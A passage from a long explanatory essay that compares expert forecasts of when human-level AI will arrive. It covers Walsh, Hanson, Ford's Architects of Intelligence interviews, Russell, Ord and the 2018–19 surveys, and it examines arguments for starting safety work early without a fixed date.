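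Grace and colleagues were reassured that Walsh's medians of 2061 and 2065 were close to their own 2057. They called his question "almost identical" to theirs, which is hard to reconcile with what they said elsewhere in the paper, that their definition was more demanding than the one Walsh had borrowed. A machine that does most professions as well as a typical human, as in Walsh's definition, should arrive before one that does every task better and more cheaply, as in theirs. Yet Walsh's experts gave the easier target a slightly later date. Either the two samples differed in a way that hid the effect of the definition, or respondents paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI.

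In 2018 Walsh published *2062*, a book for general readers. The title is a single year between his two expert medians, although the AI authors' 10% and 90% years were 74 years apart.

### Hanson's question about the past

Hanson asked how far respondents' subfields had progressed towards human level in the past twenty years, and the answers produced far later dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports about ten responses. Around half were between 5 and 10%, and almost all the rest were lower, except those from people whose subfield had already passed human level.

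At a constant pace, a subfield that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years needs 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% needs 400. Subtracting the twenty years already spent leaves 180 or 380, a small difference for such a rough estimate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson forecast that computers would be as capable as the brain in "two to four centuries." But he expected the wait to be about a century if people learned to copy individual brains into software, the subject of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In the same feature, Bostrom found "a small number of decades" credible, and Brooks expected well over a hundred years.

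AI Impacts gives two reasons to take the method seriously. Researchers know the history of their own subfield much better than the future of AI as a whole, and a question about the past leaves less room for people's optimism about projects they chose to work on.

Progress need not be linear, however. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in the past twenty years and each twenty-year period brings twice as much progress as the one before. The next period adds 20% and the one after that 40%, reaching 70% after forty years. The remaining 30% takes another seven and a half years, so the wait is about 48 years instead of 180. Starting from 5%, it is about 66 years instead of 380. AI Impacts dates the start of Hanson's survey to 2012, and 48 years from then is 2060, almost exactly what the larger surveys found. If progress was speeding up at roughly that rate, Hanson's respondents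 and those in the larger surveys could both have been right about their own questions.

The evidence conflicts on whether progress was speeding up. Of the six people who told Hanson about acceleration, only one had seen any. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said it had been slower. The survey's sample was much larger, but the median career was six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing one three-year period with the next, during a boom in their own field, and could say little about trends over decades.

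The percentages are also imprecise, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to human level in a field such as computer vision. Answering 5% instead of 10% adds two centuries to the forecast. Grace and her colleagues included questions like Hanson's in the 2016 survey. According to AI Impacts, the answers did not at a glance imply such long waits, though nobody had analysed them carefully. Hanson's forecast of centuries may therefore be due as much to his reliance on a handful of informal conversations as to his method.

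## Architects of Intelligence (2018) and its eighteen guesses

For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which human-level AI had at least a 50% chance of arriving. The 18 who answered gave an average of 2099, almost four decades later than the estimates from the 2016 and 2017 surveys. Hanson had also gathered answers by talking to colleagues, but Ford asked about the future and printed the answers as a list of years.

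The conversations took place between February and August 2018, and nearly all lasted an hour or more. The publisher transcribed and edited them, and each interviewee could then revise the text, including any remarks about timing. Ford calls the list of years a "very informal survey". Five people declined to name a year despite his urging, and most of the other 18 chose to stay anonymous. Only Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, who gave the earliest and latest guesses, answered on the record.

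### The list

| Year | Years from 2018 | Number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Brooks) |

These guesses do average 2099. Ford doesn't give the median, which is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth guesses. The two figures are so close that a few extreme answers can't explain the late average. Without Kurzweil and Brooks, the mean moves by only about two years and the median doesn't change. In the 2012–13 polls, by contrast, very late answers pulled the mean 41 years past the median.

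The five refusals matter more, but no answers from those five people could have made the list's median match the surveys either. The median for the full panel of 23 would be 2068 if all five had named earlier years than everyone else, and 2118 if all five had named later years or said "never".

A single middle figure also hides the split between the four people who expected AGI within 22 years and the 14 who thought it would take at least 50. Most of the surveys discussed so far had medians between 2040 and 2061, but only one of the 18 guesses, 2040, falls in that range. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reported that "a number of participants" believed AGI might arrive within 20 years, but only three did.

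Most of these specific-looking years are a round number of years after 2018. Eight of the 18 guesses are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years away, and five more are other multiples of ten. Three others are round calendar years (2040, 2080 and 2200), and the remaining two are Kurzweil's 2029 and another participant's 2036. Presumably people said "fifty years" or "a hundred years" and Ford added that to 2018. Someone who says "a hundred years" probably isn't ruling out 80 or 130, so the guesses are too imprecise to distinguish an average of 2099 from one of 2090 or 2110.

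### Kurzweil and Brooks

Kurzweil told Ford that he gave a range of about ten years either side of 2029 in a 1989 book and named the year itself in 1999. He had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules allow several hours of conversation, and he thought no machine could pass such a test without the full range of human intelligence.

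His main argument was that people misjudge exponential progress. After seven years, the Human Genome Project had collected 1% of the genome, and critics concluded that it would take 700 years. But the amount collected was doubling every year, so 1% was only seven doublings from completion, and the project finished seven years later. He said that the computation used for deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, was doubling every three months. He expected software to advance exponentially too, because each new level of performance gives people ideas for reaching the next. He thought experts who predicted a century or more suffered from "engineer's pessimism", extrapolating from their own struggle with one hard problem.

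This is a fair reply to straight-line extrapolations like Hanson's. It works for the genome because the genome's length is known, so everyone could agree that 1% was done. In 2018 nobody knew whether AI was 1% or 30% of the way to human level, and even with steady doubling those two starting points give quite different dates.

Kurzweil also said that expert opinion was converging on his. As he remembered it, participants at a Stanford conference called to discuss his 1999 prediction expected AGI to take hundreds of years, those at the AI@50 conference in 2006 settled on about fifty, and by 2018 the consensus was 20 to 30 years. The last two figures are doubtful. On the broader of the two AI@50 questions, most voters chose more than fifty years or "never". In 2018, only four of the 18 people on Ford's list, including Kurzweil, gave a date within thirty years. The machine-learning researchers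 whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 had estimated a 50% chance of AGI within 45 years.

Brooks called Kurzweil's 2029 date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by then, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). His own guess of 2200 fits his earlier statements, including his insistence to Tegmark that AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. The mouse forecast is more useful than the 2200 guess because it can be checked in the same year as Kurzweil's, although a mouse's intelligence is not much easier to define than a person's.

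### What the interviewees thought was missing

The other interviewees said less about years and more about what machines still couldn't do. Many of them named the same obstacle. Most AI systems in 2018 learned from examples that people had labelled, such as thousands of photographs marked "cat", while children learn mostly by watching the world. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers most responsible for deep learning, both put learning without labels near the top of their lists. So did Bostrom and Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning group. Geoffrey Hinton, the third pioneer, agreed but added that the line between the two kinds of learning was blurry. A system that predicts the next word in a text needs no human labeller, because the word that comes next is the label. (Large language models later learned largely in this way.)

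They agreed much less on how long the rest would take. LeCun thought a breakthrough in learning by observation might come in two years and take another ten to get working, or might not come for ten or twenty years. He called this "the first mountain" and said nobody knew how many more stood behind it, so AGI might take fifty years or a hundred. Bengio used the same image, which he credited to LeCun, but said, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue." He would say only that AGI was not coming in the next few years.

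Stuart Russell looked at a similar list of gaps and was more hopeful. He thought that many of the conceptual building blocks already existed, some of them for decades, in logic and in programming languages that handle probability. The two missing pieces that stood out to him were the ability to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems for the right reasons, and the ability to plan over long periods. The game-playing program AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead, but typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of muscle commands. People manage it only because they plan in large steps and fill in the small ones later, and machines could not yet invent those large steps themselves.

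Russell suspected these problems were "just waiting for a bit of inspiration", because researchers could at least describe them. When pressed, he would say he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, though he admitted this was a hedge, since medicine might extend their lives. He would not give a year. He saw no trend to extrapolate, because the missing breakthroughs did not depend on bigger datasets or faster machines.

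Russell and LeCun therefore disagreed mainly about problems that nobody had found yet. Russell was encouraged that people could name the gaps. LeCun and Bengio had seen their field discover each new problem only after solving the last, and they expected that to continue. Both views are reasonable, but neither implies a particular decade for AGI.

Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, a company set up to build AGI, but gave no date for it in his interview. He wanted systems that could learn abstract concepts and apply them to unfamiliar tasks, understand language better, and use newer methods to do the symbolic reasoning of older AI. "We're a long way from all of those," he said, though he noted that the company had passed many milestones since 2010. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, would be sufficient for general intelligence if researchers could scale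 it up enough, because the brain uses a form of it.

Bostrom didn't give a date either. He wanted machines to learn from unlabelled data, organise their knowledge by cause and effect, and plan better. He said that progress since *Superintelligence* had been faster than expected. In the book he had projected that a program would beat the best Go players in about a decade if progress continued at the same pace. It took roughly two years, partly because DeepMind devoted good people and a lot of computing power to the problem.

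LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disagreed about method, and had argued about it on the day of LeCun's interview. According to LeCun, everyone accepted that a neural network needs some built-in structure, and the dispute was over whether it needs explicit machinery for handling symbols and logic, as he took Marcus to believe, or whether a general learning method would eventually make such machinery unnecessary. If Marcus was right, deep learning could keep improving for years without reaching AGI.

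Hinton resisted the question. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining much worse at others, and he didn't think anyone would build a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Ford asked instead about a two-hour Turing test. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that a machine would pass in "somewhere between 10 and 100 years", and a very small one that it would happen before the end of the next decade. On this question he and Kurzweil did contradict each other, since both had in mind a conversation lasting hours and a date close to 2029.

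None of these remarks can safely be matched to an anonymous year on the list. Even a refusal in the printed interview doesn't prove that the speaker was one of the five, because they may have given a year privately.

### Why the guesses were so late

Ford found the average "quite pessimistic" and compared it with other surveys, whose results mostly fell between 2040 and 2050. That comparison makes his panel look more unusual than it was, because it sets his mean against other surveys' medians and leaves out the newest results. Both the 2016 survey and Walsh's had given dates in the 2060s for a 50 percent chance, about thirty years before Ford's median. Ford refers readers to AI Impacts' list of timeline surveys, which also includes a small 2005 survey of technology experts with a median of 2085 and warns that several of the groups probably contained too many optimists.

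Still, thirty years is a large gap. The earlier surveys don't support the idea that the most accomplished researchers are more cautious, which Ford's description of his group as small but "very elite" suggests. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, the most-cited researchers' median was no later than the Greek association's, and Grace and colleagues found no link between researchers' dates and their citations or seniority.

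Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference. If half of all AI researchers would have given a year before 2061, a random sample of 18 would include 14 or more who gave 2061 or later only about 1.5% of the time. But Ford chose people for their prominence, not at random, and included some who regarded deep learning as just one tool among many. He also interviewed few of the AGI enthusiasts who had made the median earlier in the 2012–13 polls. Having few of them can explain only part of the difference, because the other groups in those polls still gave dates around 2050.

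Where the interviewees lived may matter more. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in North America gave much later dates than those who had studied in Asia. The North American group expected to wait 74 years for an even chance, close to Ford's median of 75. The match could be a coincidence, because more than half of the 19 were born abroad and Ford doesn't report where they all studied, but a panel drawn largely from American institutions would probably give late dates.

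The interview setting may also have affected the guesses. In several interviews, Ford asked what stood in the way of AGI before asking when it would arrive. People who have just listed the obstacles may well give a later year than people who tick a box, as Walsh's respondents may have done after sorting occupations. But Ford asked for years rather than probabilities, which may have made the guesses earlier, as it did in the 2016 survey.

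Ford's interviewees may have had different things in mind, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Ford defines AGI as "a true thinking machine" and gives examples from films and television: HAL from *2001*, Commander Data and C-3PO. The last two are robots that walk and use their hands. A roboticist who pictured C-3PO would reasonably give a later year than someone who pictured a program able to do most office work, and Ford didn't specify in his question which he meant.

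AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that its designers asked about human-level AI in three ways because they didn't know how the framing would bias the answers. The answers for "every task" and "every occupation" were 77 years apart, more than the gap between Ford's median and the 2040 estimate from Müller and Bostrom's polls. Ford's panel may have been no more pessimistic than other researchers and may simply have imagined a more capable machine.

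### Brockman's essay collections

The literary agent John Brockman edited two books from the same period that have no such list. *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) contains short essays by a much larger group of scientists and writers, and *Possible Minds* (2019) contains 25 longer ones. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared *Possible Minds* with Ford's book and counted 45 different experts across the two, since Brooks, Russell and the computer scientist Judea Pearl appear in both.

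Brockman asked his contributors what they thought about intelligent machines, but didn't ask them all for a date. An essayist could argue that AGI was close or centuries away without committing to a year, and readers can't compare answers to a common question. Brockman's books therefore avoid the false precision of an average like 2099, but they are much harder to check against events. Bengio, Hassabis and Bostrom were just as guarded in their interviews with Ford, and most of the people who gave him a number preferred to keep their guesses anonymous.

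## Human Compatible and The Precipice: estimates just before large language models

In his 2018 interview with Ford, Stuart Russell wouldn't give a year for AGI. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) offered a rough figure of eighty years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, gave no year of its own but used an expert survey to estimate how much danger AI poses this century. Both books came out just before large language models began to change researchers' forecasts.

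### Russell's eighty years

Russell writes that people often ask him when superintelligent AI will arrive and that he usually refuses to answer. One reason is the record of failed predictions, and he quotes Simon in 1960 and Minsky in 1967 as examples. (As Muehlhauser found, Simon probably didn't mean human-level AI.) Another is that there is no clear threshold, because machines will be superhuman at biomedical research or corporate planning well before they are superhuman at everything. Finally, superintelligence depends on conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can predict when those will happen. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that this would take between five and 500 years. Forecasts can also be much too late. Russell notes that some experts hadn't expected a program to beat the world's best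 Go players until 2097.

Russell broke his own rule at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015 by saying that, barring catastrophes, superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. The meeting's rules forbade attributing remarks to anyone present, but within two hours the Daily Telegraph had quoted him by name, under a headline about robots overrunning the human race "within a generation". In Human Compatible he puts the timeline at "say, eighty years" and calls this "considerably more conservative" than the typical AI researcher's. He says recent surveys suggest that most active researchers expect human-level AI around the middle of the century.

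Eighty years from 2019 is 2099, the average of Ford's 18 guesses. But Russell may have been closer to his colleagues than he thought. He was estimating when superintelligence would arrive, while the surveys asked about human-level AI, which should come first. He also said that superintelligence would "probably" arrive within a lifetime, rather than naming a year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. A researcher who named 2060 as that year would also say that AI would probably arrive within eighty years.

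### The breakthroughs Russell thought were missing

Russell called charts that extrapolate computing power to the level of the human brain meaningless, because faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He thought that even if the leading experts combined their best ideas and had unlimited resources, their system would fail in the real world. He described four problems they would have to solve first.

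The first is language and common sense. A school science question asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine must know that people wear the skates and skate on the surface. People get much of this knowledge by reading, but reading already requires it. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to get around this problem by reading the web from 2010 to 2018. It collected over 120 million beliefs but assigned high confidence to only 3% of them. The rest included the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell nevertheless thought the basic method was right and that the language problem might not need a single big breakthrough.

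The second is learning that builds on earlier learning. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes because they knew from Einstein's theory what shape of signal to look for. Russell thought no system could learn to detect such waves from raw data alone, however large its network. It would have to invent concepts such as mass and charge, and then use them to learn more.

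He considered the third, discovering useful actions, the most important step to human-level AI. Programmers could already train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but a robot that knew only how to send currents to its motors couldn't discover for itself that standing up was worth doing. He thought an advance here could come at any moment.

The last problem is deciding what to think about. The Go program AlphaGo carried out millions or billions of computations per move, all of the same kind. Its opponent Lee Sedol probably did only a few thousand, but he chose among many kinds, such as setting a goal or ruling out a whole class of moves. Nobody knew how to organise such a mix of computations in a machine.

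Once these four were solved, Russell wrote, there might be more problems, "but not very many more". He was fairly confident of some "breathing space" because several breakthroughs were needed rather than one. If each of the four had an even chance of coming within twenty years, independently of the others, the chance of all four coming by then would be only about 6%. This reasoning is weakest in assuming independence. If one method solved several of the problems at once, most of the breathing space would disappear.

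### Marcus and Davis, Mitchell, and Hanson

Two sceptical books from 2019 named many of the same gaps. In *Rebooting AI*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that deep learning lacks common sense and that researchers should combine it with explicit knowledge of time, space and causality. On timing, they mainly argue that people misread progress. People take success on an easy problem as progress on a hard one, and they assume that a system that works some of the time will soon work all of the time. For example, a driverless car that can handle a clear motorway may still be far from handling a city in the rain.

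The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She thinks machines don't understand the situations they deal with, and that general human-level AI is "really, really far away", a phrase she borrows from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. She also passes on Oren Etzioni's advice to double, triple and quadruple your estimate. This is more of a joke than a forecast, but quadrupling the 45 years from the 2016 survey gives a date of 2196, close to Brooks's guess of 2200.

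Russell and the sceptics therefore disagreed less about what machines lacked than about how long it would take to develop, and identifying the gaps doesn't show how long filling them would take. If deep learning alone can't produce common sense, AGI needs something else, which could take five years or a hundred to develop. The sceptics' long timelines also depended on whether they were right about the limits of deep learning.

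Robin Hanson, who expected AGI to take centuries, objected to Russell's proposals in a 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. He argued that Russell was asking the whole field to change its methods eighty years ahead, before anyone knew what the dangerous systems would look like. He compared this to warning people about nuclear weapons in 1500.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2019

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) tried to find out how much the forecast date depends on the level of AI being forecast. Transformative AI usually means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. For their survey, they defined it as any AI that replaced people in at least half of economically useful work. They left this term and all competing terms out of the questions, and instead asked when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks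 that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For the two higher levels, they asked separately about a collection of specialised systems and about a single broadly capable one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the survey. The table gives waits in years from 2018. The first three columns of figures are plain medians. For the last column, the researchers combined individual curves, much as Grace and colleagues had for the 2016 survey.

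| Target | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 50% chance, combined curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
| 90% of tasks, specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 24.8 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 33.2 |
| 99% of tasks, specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 50.4 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 56.5 |

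The table shows why sources give different 50% years for this survey. The paper's abstract reports 50 years for 99% of tasks, which is 2068. AI Impacts lists 2074, which matches the combined curve for one broad system. Both are correct, but 2068 is the better figure to compare with the medians from older polls. Neither represents the survey as a whole, since the same respondents gave 2043 for specialised systems doing 90% of tasks, 25 years earlier than for 99%.

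The third conference combined several meetings on human-level AI, including the annual AGI conference, and supplied 45 of the 164 responses. After adjusting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that its attendees expected to wait less than half as long as other respondents for a broad system doing 99% of tasks. They were also more certain of their forecasts. A sample without them would probably have given a date after 2068. AGI conference attendees had also shifted the 2012–13 polls toward earlier dates.

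Some other answers suggest that respondents hadn't done the arithmetic. They saw a chart in which the computation used to train leading systems doubled every 3.5 months, and collectively gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years. That would be 34 doublings, or an increase of about twenty billion times. About half also thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the pace of AI research, so they had more faith in hardware than Russell did. Of the 157 respondents whom the researchers counted as experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one event happening within about three years, such as the arrival of fully driverless cars.

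Zhang and colleagues sent their 2019 survey to all 2,652 authors from two machine-learning conferences. They received 524 responses, but only 296 people answered the forecasting questions. The resulting 50% year was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method. However, the 2019 target was easier. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task, better than the median person paid to do them, and they no longer had to be cheaper. A similar date for an easier target could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic or, as may have happened in Walsh's survey, that they paid little attention to the definition.

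Zhang and colleagues put the original question to the people they recontacted from 2016, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The group's combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, 14 years later, in little more than three years. That is about twice as fast as in Fallenstein and Mennen's model of an honest forecaster who sees no success. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers were growing more pessimistic, and it gives no sign that timelines would later shorten.

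Researchers were already predicting earlier dates for some narrower tasks. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2059. By 2019, that date had moved to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this change reflected recent advances in language processing based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers had noticed that machines were getting better at language, but they didn't yet take this as a sign that human-level AI was closer.

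### Ord's one in ten

*The Precipice* estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord defines this as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He considers unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, the largest risk, with a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe in that period.

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice* published in Nautilus, Ord starts from the 2016 survey, which estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2061. He concludes that experts consider AGI "more likely than not within a century". He adds that even those who urge caution agree that it is "decades, not years" away.

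Ord explained how he got from there to one in ten in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he saw an 80% chance of surviving the transition in charge of our future, and so a 20% chance of losing control of it:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one in ten.

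Ord told 80,000 Hours that 50% was also the typical AI expert's figure for this century, but the survey he cites implies a higher one. If the chance reaches 50% by 2061, it must be well above 50% by 2100. According to AI Impacts, it reached 90% in 2119 in the 2019 survey. Using 90% in Ord's calculation would raise the risk from AI to 18%. But the 2016 respondents who were asked about full automation of labour gave it a 50% chance within 122 years, which implies less than 50% this century. Ord's figure is a reasonable compromise between the two, though it is not the survey's main result.

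Ord's 20% relies more on his own judgment. He based it partly on how difficult researchers were finding it to align AI with human values. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2%. Replacing Ord's 20% with those figures gives a total risk of 2.5% or 1%. The comparison is rough because Ord would count a future in which people survive under an AI's control as a catastrophe, and some respondents may not have called that "extremely bad". He treated his 10% estimate as an order of magnitude, and told 80,000 Hours that someone who said 2% would not disagree with him by much.

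The date of AGI therefore has a limited effect on Ord's risk estimate. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026), who hosts the same podcast, that his median date was 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that was capable of taking over the world and was at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. That median implies a chance far higher than 50% of such AI this century, but even certainty would only double his original 10% risk estimate to 20%. An early arrival would raise the risk further only if it made the transition itself more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time to prepare.

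## The case for urgency without a date

Ord's risk estimate depended only loosely on when AGI arrives. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell went further and tried to give readers a reason to act that would hold for a wide range of arrival dates.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) makes a case for urgency without forecasting when AGI will arrive. Christian, a science writer, starts from machine-learning systems that had already done something their designers didn't intend. For example, one model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die learned that people with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did survive more often, but only because doctors had given them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. Researchers can work on this kind of mistake now, whenever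 AGI comes, but these cases can't show how soon one could become catastrophic.

### Children, sparrows and aliens

Towards the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes the passage, in which "we have little idea when the detonation will occur", though a child who holds the bomb to one ear can hear "a faint ticking sound". The urgency comes from the children's immaturity. In the longer extract on Quotewise, a quotation site, Bostrom says that people will not be ready for superintelligence "for a long time". It would be sensible to put the bomb down and find an adult, but Bostrom, as quoted in Chace's *Book review*, thought there was almost no chance that everyone would put it down and saw no grown-up to call.

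Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would help them build nests and set off to find an egg. One asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, and an elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, with no owl to practise on, afraid that the others will return before they have finished. Bostrom doesn't say how long the search takes. Whether it takes a week or a year, the sparrows are in danger if the egg arrives before they know how to tame an owl.

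Russell compared the expected arrival of superintelligent AI to the arrival of aliens. In a 2013 talk at a London art museum, he asked the audience to imagine a message from a superior civilisation announcing that it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He said the message would cause pandemonium, yet the response to AI's expected arrival had been "underwhelming". In a later version of the talk, humanity answers the aliens' email with an out-of-office reply.

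This analogy has a date, because the aliens say when they are coming and nobody doubts that they will. Another of Russell's examples, an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, has the same problem. NASA's work on deflecting asteroids, which Russell mentions in passing, is a better comparison. NASA does this work even though no known asteroid poses a significant risk in the next hundred years, partly because it has yet to find most of the larger ones that pass near Earth. It is preparing without a date, although astronomers can at least estimate how often asteroids hit.

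Most people who worry about AI guess that it is at least decades away, according to Tegmark's list of myths about timelines, which the Future of Life Institute also published online. One of the myths is that they think it is only a few years away. They want research to start early, not the night before "some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch a machine on, because the safety problems may take decades to solve.

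Giving a date also invites misquotation. Russell's 2015 remark about his children's lifetime allowed for eighty years or more, because the children were still young. The Daily Telegraph's headline used the word "generation", which usually means 25 or 30 years, and the paper illustrated the article with Terminator robots.

Leaving out the date does not fully prevent a warning from being read as a prediction. BioEdge introduced the bomb passage as one of Bostrom's "predictions" that readers might live long enough to be enslaved by AI, then quoted him saying he had little idea when it would happen.

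### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind these passages has three premises:

1. If people build superintelligence before they know how to control it, the loss could be enormous and permanent.
2. There is a non-negligible chance that it will arrive before they are ready, if they delay preparing.
3. Preparation takes a long time, and people can't make up for a late start by hurrying.

If all three premises are true, work should start now. Bostrom thought the first was strong enough to make the prospect deserve "the utmost seriousness" even at a "moderately small probability". The third comes from Russell, who argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the right time to worry about a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long the solution will take.

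Suppose that preparation takes 20 years and can start either now or in ten years. It would finish in year 20 or year 30, so the delay matters only if AGI arrives between those two years. The table shows how likely three imaginary forecasters think that is.

| Forecaster | AGI within 20 years | Between 20 and 30 years | After 30 years, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 70% |
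| Late | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The early and middle forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but both should think that the delay adds ten percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. The late forecaster should think it adds one point. If preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe, once AGI arrives, from 20% to 10%, the delay adds one percentage point to the total risk for the first two forecasters and a tenth of a point for the third. With eight billion lives at stake, a tenth of a point is eight million expected deaths, so even the late forecaster has a reason to start now.

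The second premise is the one that requires a timeline estimate. It doesn't need a year by which AGI is 50% likely, only some probability that AGI arrives within a particular period. Someone as certain as Rodney Brooks that AGI was far off would put zero in the middle column and see no reason to hurry. If the probability is tiny but not zero, the argument starts to resemble Pascal's Wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs almost any doubt. Oren Etzioni made that comparison. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the comparison wouldn't apply if the chance were more than tiny.

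The date also affects what kind of work is worth doing. The early forecaster thinks a 20-year programme has an 80% chance of finishing too late and should look for work that would help within a few years. (The example treats preparation as all or nothing. In practice a half-finished programme might help, which would strengthen the case for starting now.)

Robin Hanson objects to the third premise. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, he denies that AI is like the asteroid of 2069. He thinks the warning is only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time, and that we will know a lot more a decade beforehand. Until then, he would save resources and wait. In the example, waiting would work if ten years taught people enough to finish the job in five, because they would be ready in year 15, earlier than if they had started at once. But some of that knowledge might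 come only from the early work, and Hanson's plan also requires people to recognise the last decade when it begins.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's main evidence against waiting for experts to agree comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, probably the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's Times, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

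This is good evidence that an eminent expert's dismissal can be worth very little, but "essentially solved" is too strong. Szilard didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction, and physicists had no good candidate until they discovered fission in uranium at the end of 1938. The idea came overnight, but the first reactor didn't run until nine years later, in 1942, so anyone who took the idea seriously had years to prepare. Russell also thought that AI needed several breakthroughs, so Szilard's single idea is a poor model for Russell's own view.

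People also remember the story because the expert was wrong. Tegmark lists Rutherford with Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. But he also mentions the fusion power plants and flying cars that never came. These examples show that experts err in both directions, but they don't show how often.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general case against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors feigning indifference did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of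 three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

In Yudkowsky's explanation, each person was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, only warning signs that people could always dispute.

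He gives several reasons why experts might not see AGI coming:

- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.
- The timing of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else judges by their own knowledge, and to them the problem looks harder.
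- Researchers judge difficulty by their current tools. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student could do in a week anything that neural-network researchers had been able to do at all about five years earlier.

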